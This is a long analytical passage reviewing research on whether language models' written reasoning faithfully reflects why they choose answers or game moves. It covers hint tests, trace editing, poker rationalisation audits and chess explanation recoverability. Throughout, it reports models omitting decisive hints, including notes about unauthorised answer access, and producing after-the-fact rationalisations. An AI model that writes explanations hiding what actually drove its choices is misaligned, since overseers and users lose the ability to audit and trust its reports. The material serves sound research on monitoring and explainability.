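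In the flush hand, a reader can predict from the written 35% that the agent would still call if it needed 30% equity and would fold if it needed 40%, which is more than the call alone reveals. However, an explanation can predict behaviour without describing its cause. If the bishop-trading model always wrote that trades help the side with more pieces, a reader would correctly expect it to trade whenever it was ahead, even if something else caused the trades. An explanation can also be faithful but no help in prediction, as when a rock-paper-scissors player truthfully writes "I choose at random". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) accordingly treats predictability as a measure of usefulness.

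### Planting a hint

Since nobody can directly read off a model's reasoning process, researchers often create one influence themselves and see whether the trace mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
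4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

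In April 2025, Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were notes that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

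Later results are more favourable but harder to interpret. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases where a model followed a written hint, it acknowledged the hint in its trace 69.7% of the time, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the gap, but the hosted model may also have changed, and the two studies may have differed in what they counted as an acknowledgement.

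Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the standard used. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For the professor hint alone, Young's two-stage classifier, which accepts a mention of the professor, gave 97.3%, while a judge that required the argument to depend on the hint gave 53.9%. The professor hint was the most openly acknowledged kind under the two-stage classifier and the second least under the judge.

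Some of the apparent influence may also be due to chance. When Young only moved the target option to the first position, models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance switches occur at about that rate, they would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in which a model seemed to follow a hint about its own supposed earlier answer. In those cases, a trace that didn't mention the hint would not be leaving out a cause of the switch.

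In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared models' thinking text with the answers users see. In 55.4% of cases where a model followed a hint, words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking text. In 11.8%, they appeared in neither text. A game log that keeps only the final explanation would therefore lose much of the evidence of what influenced the model.

An auditor might try to fill such gaps by questioning the agent afterwards. Mehta (2026) tested this with 11 models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* The models mentioned hints unprompted in 20.7% of all trials, including those where the hint had no effect on the answer. When then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

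Mehta takes this as evidence that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them, but the question was leading. In a separate control without hints, models told to look for them reported some in 68.2% of trials. That figure may be too high, because Mehta's detector searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and may have counted responses that correctly said there were no hints. Still, if an agent agrees after a game that it overlooked a bishop, that is weak evidence that the oversight caused its error.

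### Editing the reasoning

Hint tests look for an influence missing from the text. Another group of tests asks whether the text itself has any influence. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected traces from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered them in four ways:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
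- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the text without seeing the question, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced the text with rows of dots, in case the model only benefited from the extra computation.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace correctly multiplies the two to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% but chose 4.67% from the list of options. Swapping 35% for 18% in the flush hand is the same kind of test.

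The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Rewording the trace barely affected accuracy, and dots in its place gave no benefit. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large model did, perhaps because the large model could more often answer without reasoning.

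Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern with a stricter procedure. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then answered incorrectly 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a hard reasoning set. They used different kinds of error for the mathematics than for the other sets, but when they altered numbers in the hard set's multistep arithmetic too, the rate there was 64.5%.

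Gemma answers only 58% of the hard questions correctly, so some of these failures might have happened on a second attempt even without the corrupted step. However, Jia and Mu found that the continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted material than those that ignored it, which suggests that the corrupted step often caused the error.

Anthropic's finding that its models mentioned hints less often on harder questions is compatible with this one, although the two seem to conflict. On a hard problem, a model may need to write out its reasoning to get from one step to the next and still leave out what made it favour an answer.

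If editing the reasoning text leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used that text, or it may have used it but had another way to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of the square root of 144, which a model can either calculate or remember, so deleting the calculation doesn't change the answer. This ambiguity is less of a problem for an auditor, because correcting the step would not have changed the move in either case.

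If a model's answer changes after its trace is edited, the change may not reflect the model's usual reliance on the trace, because the edited text may be unlike anything it would normally write. A small edit, such as replacing one percentage with another, reduces this risk.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation without further verification. They require the answer to depend on the written steps and the text to disclose every critical cause. They also require sound reasoning, although they acknowledge that a model can reason badly and report it faithfully. An audit trail has to drop the soundness requirement, or an accurate record of a mistake would count as unfaithful. They are partly concerned with how people use traces. GPT-4o, working from excerpts, classified 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought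 as relying on the text as an account of the model's computation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that any short text must omit some of what happens inside a large network, so a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. With three small models, they reproduced the usual result that at least 80% of traces omit the hint that changed the answer. To test whether those traces still affected the answer, they replaced each trace with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

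Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this probability rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses. They interpret the rise as a sign that the traces are incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces, independently each time, would also reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. They argue that chance alone would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for two other kinds stayed almost flat. A hint that models almost never mention would also produce a flat curve. In any case, a game log contains one trace per move, so other traces that the agent might have written don't help an auditor.

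Their strongest evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let x be the question and c the trace written without the hint, and let xₕ and cₕ be the versions with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect comes from removing the hint but keeping the trace that the model wrote under its influence. For the professor hint, it was reliably above zero in all three models and all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. It was often about as large as the direct effect. (The judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was poor, with a precision of 36%, but other parts of the analysis held up when the authors kept only traces with none of the hint's words.)

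A hint that the trace never mentions can therefore influence the answer through the trace's text, but this doesn't show that the intermediate steps did. Lanham and colleagues observed that traces almost always state the answer near the end. A trace that ends by recommending option B should make B more likely, even if B was already the model's answer before it wrote anything. Testing whether a particular step affected the answer requires editing that step.

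Part of the disagreement is about whether the word "unfaithful" covers incomplete traces. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) classes incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a trace can be necessary for the answer while omitting information from the prompt that also matters. In the latest version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not list every internal computation, but still regard omitting a decisive hint as actively misleading.

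The fourth condition for an audit trail, that the written steps influenced the choice, is narrower than faithfulness. Whether a trace mentions a hint does not settle whether its other steps influenced the choice. Editing tests show that the written steps influence the choice for some models and tasks but not for others.

But the condition can hold even when the trace omits the cause of an error. Suppose the prompt in the flush hand includes a remark that players at this table love to bluff. The remark leads the agent to write 35% instead of 20%, and the agent never mentions bluffing. Changing the number to 18% makes it fold, so the number did influence the call. An auditor can find the faulty step and correct it, as Zaman and Srivastava's argument would suggest. But the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent had confused one card to come with two. Barez and colleagues worry about this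 kind of misdiagnosis.

### What a wrong explanation does to a reader

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such text affects people who can't check it. They recruited high school graduates and gave each eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a small bonus when they were right. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what accompanied the answer.

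| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the trace made people more willing to accept correct answers but didn't help them detect errors. Readers shown the whole faulty derivation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, the same share as readers shown no explanation. Among the answers that participants accepted, 41.9% were wrong with the trace and 47.3% without any explanation. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade readers whether or not the answer is right. Each condition had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point advantage of seeing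 both sides could be chance.

The participants' ratings are better evidence about plausibility. They rated the full trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, the lowest share for any explanation. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83.0%, although a different model wrote it afterwards and it played no part in producing the answer.

### From quiz questions to games

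If a game has a good engine, much of the danger in that experiment goes away, because the engine's evaluation will expose a losing sacrifice however fluently the agent defends it. But the engine cannot show whether the agent made the sacrifice for the reasons it gave. A reader who has confirmed the blunder and found a matching mistake in the text may well be more inclined to believe that the mistake caused the blunder.

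The rates from hint tests don't transfer to games. They come from hints planted in quiz questions that models can often answer without writing anything, and they change with the wording of the hint and the choice of judge. The tests do show that a model can write a detailed, coherent argument that leaves out what decided the answer, so the coherence of a game trace is not evidence that it is complete. The editing results suggest that the written reasoning should affect the agent's move more in positions it finds hard than in familiar openings or obvious recaptures. This extrapolates from fairly small models and questions with a single answer, while a game agent may have several good moves or only one legal move.

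Games make better tests possible. To check whether the bishop-trading model's explanation reflects why it chose the move, a researcher can add a second defender to the pawn on e5 and leave the rest of the board unchanged. An engine can confirm that the capture is now a mistake, since otherwise there might be another good reason for it. If the model still takes the knight and writes a new justification, the original explanation probably had little to do with the move.

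## Game tests of whether the written reasoning carries the move

A model that writes about a move before playing it may be working out the move, or it may have already chosen the move and be filling in reasons. Three studies from 2026 try to distinguish these cases in chess, four-in-a-row and poker. In an earlier poker test, Wang found that models almost always play the action they name in their last line, so the uncertainty is about whether the text above that line affects the choice. Only the four-in-a-row study changes that text and makes the same model choose again.

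### Recovering a chess move from its explanation

If an explanation contains the real reason for a move, a reader should be able to identify the move even when the move's name is blanked out. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, calls this property "move recoverability".

The test uses 200 endgame puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one reference solution. GPT-4.1-mini generated a move and an explanation for every puzzle in three styles: a brief comment, a calculation and a lesson. Software then removed the move notation from the explanation, and a decoder model had to name the move from the position and the masked text. When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the move it had generated in 38–40% of cases, depending on the style, and the correct move in only 6–9%.

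The second figure is poor mostly because GPT-4.1-mini plays chess badly. The model found the reference solution in only 7–9.5% of attempts, and about half of its moves were illegal or unreadable. A faithful explanation of a wrong move should lead the reader to that same move, so the figure is weak evidence that the explanations are unfaithful.

The 38–40% is also less impressive than it seems, because the decoder is the model that chose the move and it sees the same position, so it might have picked the same move again without any explanation. With Llama-3.3-70B as the decoder, recovery falls to 7–8%, and with Qwen3-32B to 6–10%. For these two decoders, Parfenova checked how much the explanation adds, using 50 of the puzzles and all three styles. The table gives the share of generated moves that each decoder recovered.

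| What the decoder saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

With the masked explanation, Llama got 11 answers right instead of 7, out of about 150, a difference that could easily be chance. The last row shows that both decoders can do the task when the text contains the answer, but not that they could follow a good chess argument. When they tried to solve the full set of puzzles themselves, Llama produced a legal move in only 7% of attempts and Qwen in 5%, partly because many answers contained no readable move. A strong player might get much more out of the same text.

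Masking also causes problems. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), an earlier work on explanations in general, describes two ways an observer can predict a model's output without learning anything from its reasons. The observer may guess from the input alone, or the explanation may restate the output. But it also notes that restating the output does not make an explanation bad.

A masked explanation may lose too much of the original reasoning or still reveal too much of the answer. Chess players normally name squares when they explain a move, and Parfenova's most thorough mask removes every square. This also removes reasons such as "the king gets to d6 before Black's", which may be the whole point of an endgame move. The milder mask used for the 38–40% result keeps words such as "promotion", which can reveal the move. In an audit of 60 explanations, 57% still contained such clues.

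Recoverability would still be only a proxy for faithfulness even if the masking were perfect and a grandmaster did the decoding. The bishop-trading model's remark about the pawn on e5 is unfaithful, yet any reader could infer the capture from it. If the model gave its true reason, "I trade whenever I can", the move would be harder to infer in a position with three possible trades.

Familiar chess vocabulary can also point to a move without improving it. In pawn endings, explanations that mentioned a typical idea, such as a passed pawn, led the decoder to the generated move 55% of the time, compared with 26% for explanations that didn't. The moves were correct 14% and 11% of the time, respectively.

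Parfenova's other experiment comes closer to testing the fourth condition, that the written steps influenced the choice. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, assigned a probability to every legal move in 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation in its prompt. In the brief-comment set, the correct move was among the model's top three in 42% of puzzles without an explanation, but in only 26% when the prompt included a brief comment from a different puzzle. The share fell from 40% to 22% with calculations from a different puzzle, and from 36% to 30% with lessons from a different puzzle.

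The model is evidently influenced by irrelevant chess talk, even when ignoring it would help. The right explanation made no reliable difference to the correct move's rank when it was thoroughly masked. Unmasked, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's own move to first place in 40–60% of puzzles but did not improve the correct move's rank.

This shows that the text a model reads can change which move it prefers, which must be true for a trace to influence a choice. But Qwen was reading explanations written by GPT-4.1-mini. Nobody changed GPT-4.1-mini's own text and asked it to choose again, and Parfenova describes the setting as post-hoc explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these explanations influenced the move it accompanied.

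A model sometimes plays the right move but gives a false account of it. In a small pilot with positions from a book, a model found the correct pawn push in an endgame that White can only draw, but explained that the push starts a winning plan. In a tic-tac-toe example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), X holds the top and centre squares of the middle column and O holds the bottom one. The model writes that there are two O pieces and a single empty square. Both claims are false, yet its move is optimal.

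That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because four of the six empty squares in that position, the corners, are optimal moves. Still, an auditor looking for false statements would flag both traces, even though neither false statement led to a worse move.

### From traces to search trees

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of whether a player that writes out several moves ahead uses what it finds there. The game is four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, and unlike in Connect Four, a player can claim any empty square. Of the 27 language models in the tournament, 14 had full traces that the researchers could read. The other 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, provide summaries at most, so their logs fail the first condition for an audit trail.

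Chen and colleagues turned 9,696 traces into search trees by having GPT-5 read each one and list the moves being considered. Each move the player considers making goes at depth 1. The opponent's replies to that move go beneath it at depth 2, the player's answers to those at depth 3, and so on. The trees exclude squares that the player mentions only while describing the board. This matters because a plain text search found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human annotator counted 6.3 moves.

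They checked the trees against the annotator's on 140 traces, using the similarity score

1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (size of the larger tree)

The average was 0.956, and three-quarters of the trees matched exactly. GPT-5 was slightly worse at recovering deeper moves, but it listed about as many of them as the annotator did.

The trees are shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), so a typical trace stops at or before the opponent's first reply. The comparable figure for people is four to six plies, but it comes from the method in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which infers a person's search from the moves they play. The human figure may therefore include lookahead that people wouldn't put into words, while the 1.78 counts only what the models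 wrote.

Experience also affects how far ahead people look. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that people facing an unfamiliar game quickly imagine how it might go, without looking far ahead. But their model of an experienced four-in-a-row player searches about five plies deep.

### Two ways to choose from the same tree

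Chen and colleagues compared several formulas for predicting the move, to find out how players choose from their trees. All of the formulas start from a heuristic value h(s) for a position s, which adds up the player's features, such as three in a row and control of the centre, and subtracts the opponent's. A fitted factor, C, sets how much the patterns of the side to move count relative to the other side's.

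The full-tree model starts at the end of each written line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for it:

- V(s) = h(s) where the written line ends.
- V(s) = the largest V among the next positions if the player is to move.
- V(s) = the smallest V among the next positions if the opponent is to move.

The myopic model ignores everything after the player's own move, and sets V(s) = h(s) for the position right after each candidate. If V(a) is the value of the position after candidate a, both models give that candidate the probability

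P(a) = exp V(a) / Σ_b exp V(b)

where the sum runs over all the candidates in the tree. A third model, the discount model, gives the deeper positions an adjustable weight γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 it is the same as the myopic model.

Suppose a player considers two moves and writes down two possible opponent replies to each. Move A makes three in a row, but one of the replies lets the opponent threaten to win in two places at once. Move B is quieter.

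| Candidate | Value right after the move | Values after the written replies | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 and 1 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The myopic model gives A a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. The full-tree model gives A only 0.7% and B the rest. If the player writes down the reply that refutes A but still plays A, the myopic model has predicted its choice far better.

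Across the tournament, the myopic model fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13 players with enough data. Only the myopic model predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree model did on 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every player. A second analysis with more general features gave the same ranking, but γ stayed between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, so these players may make some use of their deeper lines.

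The full-tree model may also have done poorly because the written trees are very uneven. In the 140 annotated traces, the human reader counted 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so at least three-quarters of the candidates had no reply. The full-tree model therefore often compares a position in which the opponent has replied with one in which the opponent has yet to move, and a reply usually makes a position look worse.

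In the example, suppose the player prefers A and checks only that move, finding one reply that lowers its value to 1. B stays at 2 because the player wrote no reply to it. The full-tree model then predicts B, even if the obvious reply would have lowered B to 0. So a sensible player that checked its preferred move and still played it would look myopic.

Chen and colleagues simulated choices from both models, and their fitting procedure correctly distinguished the two for 12 of the 13 players. That makes a fault in the fitting unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a player of this kind, which neither model describes.

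When players consider only a few moves, knowing which candidates they list greatly improves the prediction. Players that consider more candidates also tend to win more, while search depth predicts results less well. An auditor may therefore learn more from noticing that the best move is missing from the list than from finding a mistake in a long variation.

### Cutting paragraphs out of the trace

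The same paper's most direct test of the fourth condition, and the most direct in the three studies, is an experiment that doesn't depend on these formulas. For three of the players, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace according to whether it described the board, analysed a particular candidate, confirmed the final choice or made a general remark. Chen and colleagues deleted some of the paragraphs, returned the rest to the player as its own reasoning, and made it answer immediately. The table shows how often each player changed its move. As a control, they ran the same test but deleted the longest analysis of a move the player had rejected.

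| Deleted from the trace | Chosen move's analysis | Longest analysis of another move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole analysis | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the player's own candidate moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

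Deleting only the final decision from the trace changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting everything about the chosen move had a large effect, which is good evidence that the text influences the choice, but the players still chose the same move on 40–68% of turns. This may be because the description of the board stays in the trace. If it already mentions that Black is about to complete a row, a player may need nothing more to find the block.

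The second row of the table shows that once the paragraphs that mention only the player's own candidate moves are restored, the rest of the analysis hardly matters. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect on the decision.

However, the restored paragraphs can include the player's verdict on the move. Suppose a player writes that the square in row 1, column 4 would give it three in a row, works out in a second paragraph that the opponent cannot block both ends, and concludes in a third that the move is strong. The first and third paragraphs are restored because they mention only the player's own move, while the second is left out. The player then reads that the move is strong and plays it. The result suggests that players don't need to reread the lookahead before they answer, but the lookahead could still have produced the verdict when the player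 first wrote its reasoning.

Resampling, the method that *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) recommends, could settle this. A researcher cuts the trace at some point, has the model write the rest again many times, and sees how the outcomes change. In decision-making tasks, edits made by hand had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. In four-in-a-row, a researcher could remove the lookahead and everything after it, then count how often the player reaches a different verdict when it must continue without the lookahead.

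Until someone runs that test, an auditor who finds a mistake three plies deep shouldn't assume that it caused the move. A false claim about the move's immediate effect is more likely to have caused it.

Ignoring deep lines may be sensible because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a player that loses track of the board as it looks ahead has good reason not to rely on the distant positions it predicts. The habit may also depend on training. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found that a chess model's reasoning stayed consistent with its moves when it had learned from whole lines of play, but not from single best moves.

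### Auditing explanations at the poker table

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, work with no-limit Texas hold'em. (Their first author is not the Wang of the earlier poker test.) Six language models played at tables that also included five simple programs, each with a fixed style such as cautious or very aggressive. The researchers recorded every decision from three views:

- In the first-person view, the player explains itself before acting. It labels its hand weak, medium or strong, and states its attitude to risk, its goal and the action it intends.
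- In the second-person view, the player keeps a profile of each opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as aggressiveness and tolerance of risk. It updates these after every hand.
- In the third-person view, a language model acting as judge compares the explanation with the action, the profiles, and quantities such as pot odds and a simulated estimate of equity. A rule-based program makes a separate check.

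The judges scored each explanation for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and marked whether it was probably a rationalisation, meaning a justification made up to fit the action. Across 2,427 decisions, they marked 43% of the explanations as probable rationalisations. The share was 31% before any shared cards were on the table, 61% after the first three, and 64–65% in the last two betting rounds. Under the rule-based check, the share also rose in later rounds, from 15% to 39%. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

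The audit measures whether the claims, the action and the facts agree, but not whether the stated reasons produced the action. Under its instructions, the judge must give a stated hand strength a score of 2 or less if it doesn't match the simulated one. Any major contradiction should also bring the overall faithfulness score down to 2 or less.

On this form, the agent that overestimated its equity in the flush hand might have written "medium" for a hand that the simulation rates as weak. The judge would have to mark the claim down and would probably call the explanation a rationalisation, even though the agent would have folded if its estimate had been corrected. But an agent that picks its action first and then fills in labels to match could get full marks.

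Players may find it harder to judge a hand once shared cards are on the table. If so, the rise from 31% to 61% would partly reflect more wrong estimates. According to the paper, players receive the simulated equity, but the printed prompt includes only the pot odds and no equity. Giving players the exact equity and its label in every round would help separate the two explanations. If the rationalised share still doubled after the first shared cards, misjudged hands could not be the main cause.

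Another result seems to be an artefact of the check's rules. The rule-based check classed all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the others. It is hard to believe that players never gave an honest reason for a big bet. These 278 actions make up more than half of the actions the check classed as rationalised.

So the audit covers the second and third conditions, whether the claims are true and whether the move fits them, but not the fourth.

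### How far to trust the judges

The six models that played also served as the judges. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's faithfulness scores with a rule-based reference using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the decisions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations for individual judges were between 0.29 and 0.39. Combining the judges' scores raised the correlation to 0.78.

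They attribute most of that improvement to averaging out the judges' different standards. But the two comparisons may not use the same rules, because an appendix repeats the six lower figures as results for a stricter check based on pot odds and bet sizes. A judge of explanations has no particular reason to agree with a program that grades bets, so the low figures don't show that the judges judged poorly.

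Agreement with the rules was weakest where the audit found the most rationalisation. The six correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 in the last betting round, and they were much lower for strong hands (0.06–0.22) than for weak ones (0.37–0.46). The difference between 61% and 65% in the later rounds therefore means little. The jump from 31% to 61% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in the explanations, though not necessarily in their faithfulness.

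The six judges agreed fairly well about which explanations were better, and less well about the exact scores. Their agreement is useful for ranking players, but they all worked from the same instructions, so they would all make the same mistake of treating a wrong estimate as unfaithful.

The judges did best at saying whether a player had overrated or underrated an opponent's aggressiveness or risk tolerance, and were right in 95% to nearly 100% of cases. For this task, the judge received both the player's ratings and the measured statistics, and only had to compare their order. When the same judges scored how well the profiles matched, the correlations between their scores and the measured mismatch ranged from 0.12 to 0.72.

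### Changing what a player believes about its opponents

One TriEx experiment does change something the player wrote, the profiles that go into the prompt at each decision. Wang and colleagues changed a single trait score, left all the words alone and reran the decision. The changes were large, such as moving an aggressiveness score from 0.5 to 0.92 or 0.08. On average, 26% of actions differed from the original game when they changed aggressiveness, and 27% when they changed risk tolerance.

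Rerunning the same decisions with nothing changed also altered 15–29% of actions, depending on the model. For most models, changing the aggressiveness score added little or nothing to that rate. Llama-4-Maverick showed the clearest increase, from about 29% to 32%.

Wang and colleagues instead argue from the direction of the effects, reporting that 88–89% went the way one would expect. Their figures for individual models are hard to reconcile with this. Qwen3-32B raised about four percentage points more often both when its opponents' aggressiveness score went up and when it went down. A difference between the original games and the reruns would explain that better than any use of the profile. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that players act on the beliefs they write down.

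With these models and settings, up to about three in ten moves would have changed even without an edit to the trace. In the poker flush hand, a single fold after changing 35% to 18% would therefore be little evidence that the edit caused it. The researcher would need to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent folds.

A player may also act on beliefs about its opponent that it never writes down. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tries to read these beliefs from the model's internal activations.

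## What the network represents but does not write

Much of what a language model computes never becomes text. For every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model turns only the last layer's activations directly into words. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) compare a model's trace with what they can recover from the network while the model works out what kind of opponent it faces.

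The game is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more within a single round, but the opponent may respond by cooperating less in later rounds.

The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five simple programs. One program always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Grim cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever. The prompt included the payoffs and the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round, but it did not include the type of opponent.

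### Asking after every sentence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut each trace off after every sentence and asked the model a multiple-choice question, either which of the five types the opponent was or whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each option. They call the probabilities for the opponent's type the model's belief about its opponent.

They also deleted one sentence at a time, ran the rest of the original trace through the model, and measured how much its predictions changed in each later sentence. For a single token, the change is

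Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability of token w with the full trace, q(w) is its probability with the sentence missing, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if the deletion changes nothing. Neighbouring sentences tend to affect each other most, so the researchers counted two sentences as linked only if the effect was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart in the same round.

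The main example is round 14 of a game against the program that always cooperates, where defecting is best because it earns 5 points every round instead of 3.

- **Sentences 1–10.** The model repeats the prompt. It leans towards cooperating and has not yet identified the opponent.
- **Sentence 11.** It writes that the opponent has cooperated in "almost all rounds". The probability of "always cooperates" rises above the 20% expected by chance.
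- **Sentences 12–33.** It rereads the history several times, often starting again with "Wait", and the probability swings up and down.
- **Sentence 34.** About halfway through, it writes, "So regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated." The probability settles at a high level.
- **From about sentence 39.** The probability of defecting jumps and stays high until the end.

Deleting sentence 11 changes the model's predictions for the later sentences in which its belief settles. Sentence 11 is also slightly wrong, since this opponent never defects. An auditor checking facts would flag it, but the model had corrected the mistake by the time it chose. The readings after each sentence help show which errors lasted until the decision.

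The deletion test keeps the later sentences as the model first wrote them, so it shows only which earlier text they depend on, not whether the model would have chosen differently. Resampling would test that while avoiding artificial edits, which Macar found that models often ignore. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also uses resampling to link pairs of sentences. The model rewrites the trace from the earlier sentence onwards, and the link is measured by how often the later sentence reappears with roughly the same meaning.

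### Right answers that the model gave up

Across all 250 games, the results depended heavily on the opponent. The table shows the readings before the model wrote anything and after the full trace, and the median point in the trace where its belief stopped changing.

| Opponent | Correct type, before and after | Probability of best action, before and after | Belief settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 90.6%, 96.0% | 34.2%, 93.6% | 29% |
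| Always cooperates | 1.7%, 87.8% | 27.1%, 83.3% | 40% |
| Random | 0.0%, 26.1% | 32.0%, 86.8% | 67% |
| Grim | 9.7%, 20.7% | 40.7%, 87.9% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3%, 51.4% | 71.3%, 35.2% | 88% |

The choice of action settled much later, at a median of 98% of the trace. That figure probably overstates how late the decision came, because it marks when the probability stops changing rather than when one option becomes the most likely. In round 14, defection was clearly the most likely choice from soon after halfway.

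For every opponent, changes in belief also predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. This would be expected if the belief shaped the choice, but a model that habitually reviews the history, names the opponent and then compares payoffs would produce the same order even if naming the opponent did not affect its choice.

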